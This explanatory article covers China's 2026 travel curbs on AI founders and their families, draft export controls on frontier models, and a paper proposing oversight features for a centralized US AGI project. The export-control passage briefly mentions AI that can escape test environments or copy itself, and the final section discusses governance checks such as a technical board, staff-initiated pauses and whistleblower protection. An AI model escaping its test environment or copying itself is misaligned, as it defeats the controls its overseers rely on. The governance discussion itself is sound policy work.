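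By September the authorities had begun telling some founders and company heads that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) bases this on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear how many families the rule affects. Separate, public rules have let China stop people from leaving since September 15 if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Citizens who break technology export rules could also lose the right to leave.

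On October 16 the government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at hacking, escaping from test environments or copying itself, unless it is already public. Companies would need a license to export the weights or code of a frontier model. A model would count as frontier if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranked in the top ten on a major leaderboard. The Biden administration chose the same computing threshold for closed weights.

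Foreign customers could still use these models through websites and cloud services. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) describes the aim as keeping the technology in China while earning money from access to it. Leading American labs already sell their models this way.

The draft might not end open-weight releases. Companies would get an "automatic license" to publish weights, and Colville thinks officials mainly want to monitor releases. An automatic license for physical goods usually takes ten working days, but China has never used one for technology. Within a week of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had permission to publish models and let foreigners use them, according to state media cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Still, Colville points out that the licenses would let officials delay or block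 a release later. If they did, American labs would lose their most visible competitors, and outsiders would find it harder to tell how long a hidden American lead lasted.

Restricting people has drawbacks too. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that founders are moving to Singapore, some before they have built anything. They want American investors, and several newcomers cited the family travel rules as a reason not to go back. "It’s suffocating there," one said. The article describes the export ban as already law, while the October accounts call it a draft that officials might approve by the end of the year.

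In 2026 China's best-known AI researchers needed permission to leave the country, but its companies released the weights of many of their best models. American researchers could work for almost anyone, but their employers kept the weights of their best models private. China's example shows that a government can control researchers strictly without hiding the models they make, at least while it wants foreigners to use those models.

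### Checks inside a closed project

If the United States created a merged project, outside evaluators, customers and competitors could no longer examine most of its work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether to create such a project, but proposes ways for people inside it to catch mistakes.

A civilian board of technical experts would decide whether the project could train a larger model or start using a new one internally. Congress would give the board legal authority, and the most serious decisions would require more than a simple majority. The Manhattan Project had a weaker version of this. Its Interim Committee advised the president on nuclear policy, but the four physicists who advised the committee weren't full members, and nobody had to follow their recommendations.

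Staff would have a formal way to dissent, and a representative would present their case so they could stay anonymous. Even a junior researcher could briefly halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The power to halt runs would give a spy or saboteur an easy way to slow the project, but the paper considers this a smaller risk than missing a warning. It also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about what an AI might do.

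In the paper, a separate intelligence team would track China's progress, because the people building the AI might exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify going faster. Some Manhattan Project scientists later regretted the risks they had taken because of a German bomb program that turned out to be far behind.

The paper's plan for the board has a practical weakness, which it partly acknowledges. The board would need experts independent of the labs, but many people who understand frontier models might already work for the project. The paper suggests recruiting from the government's AI testing center and from nonprofits such as METR. But after a few years of strict secrecy, those people might know little about the newest models until they joined the board, and they would then depend on the project for most of their information.
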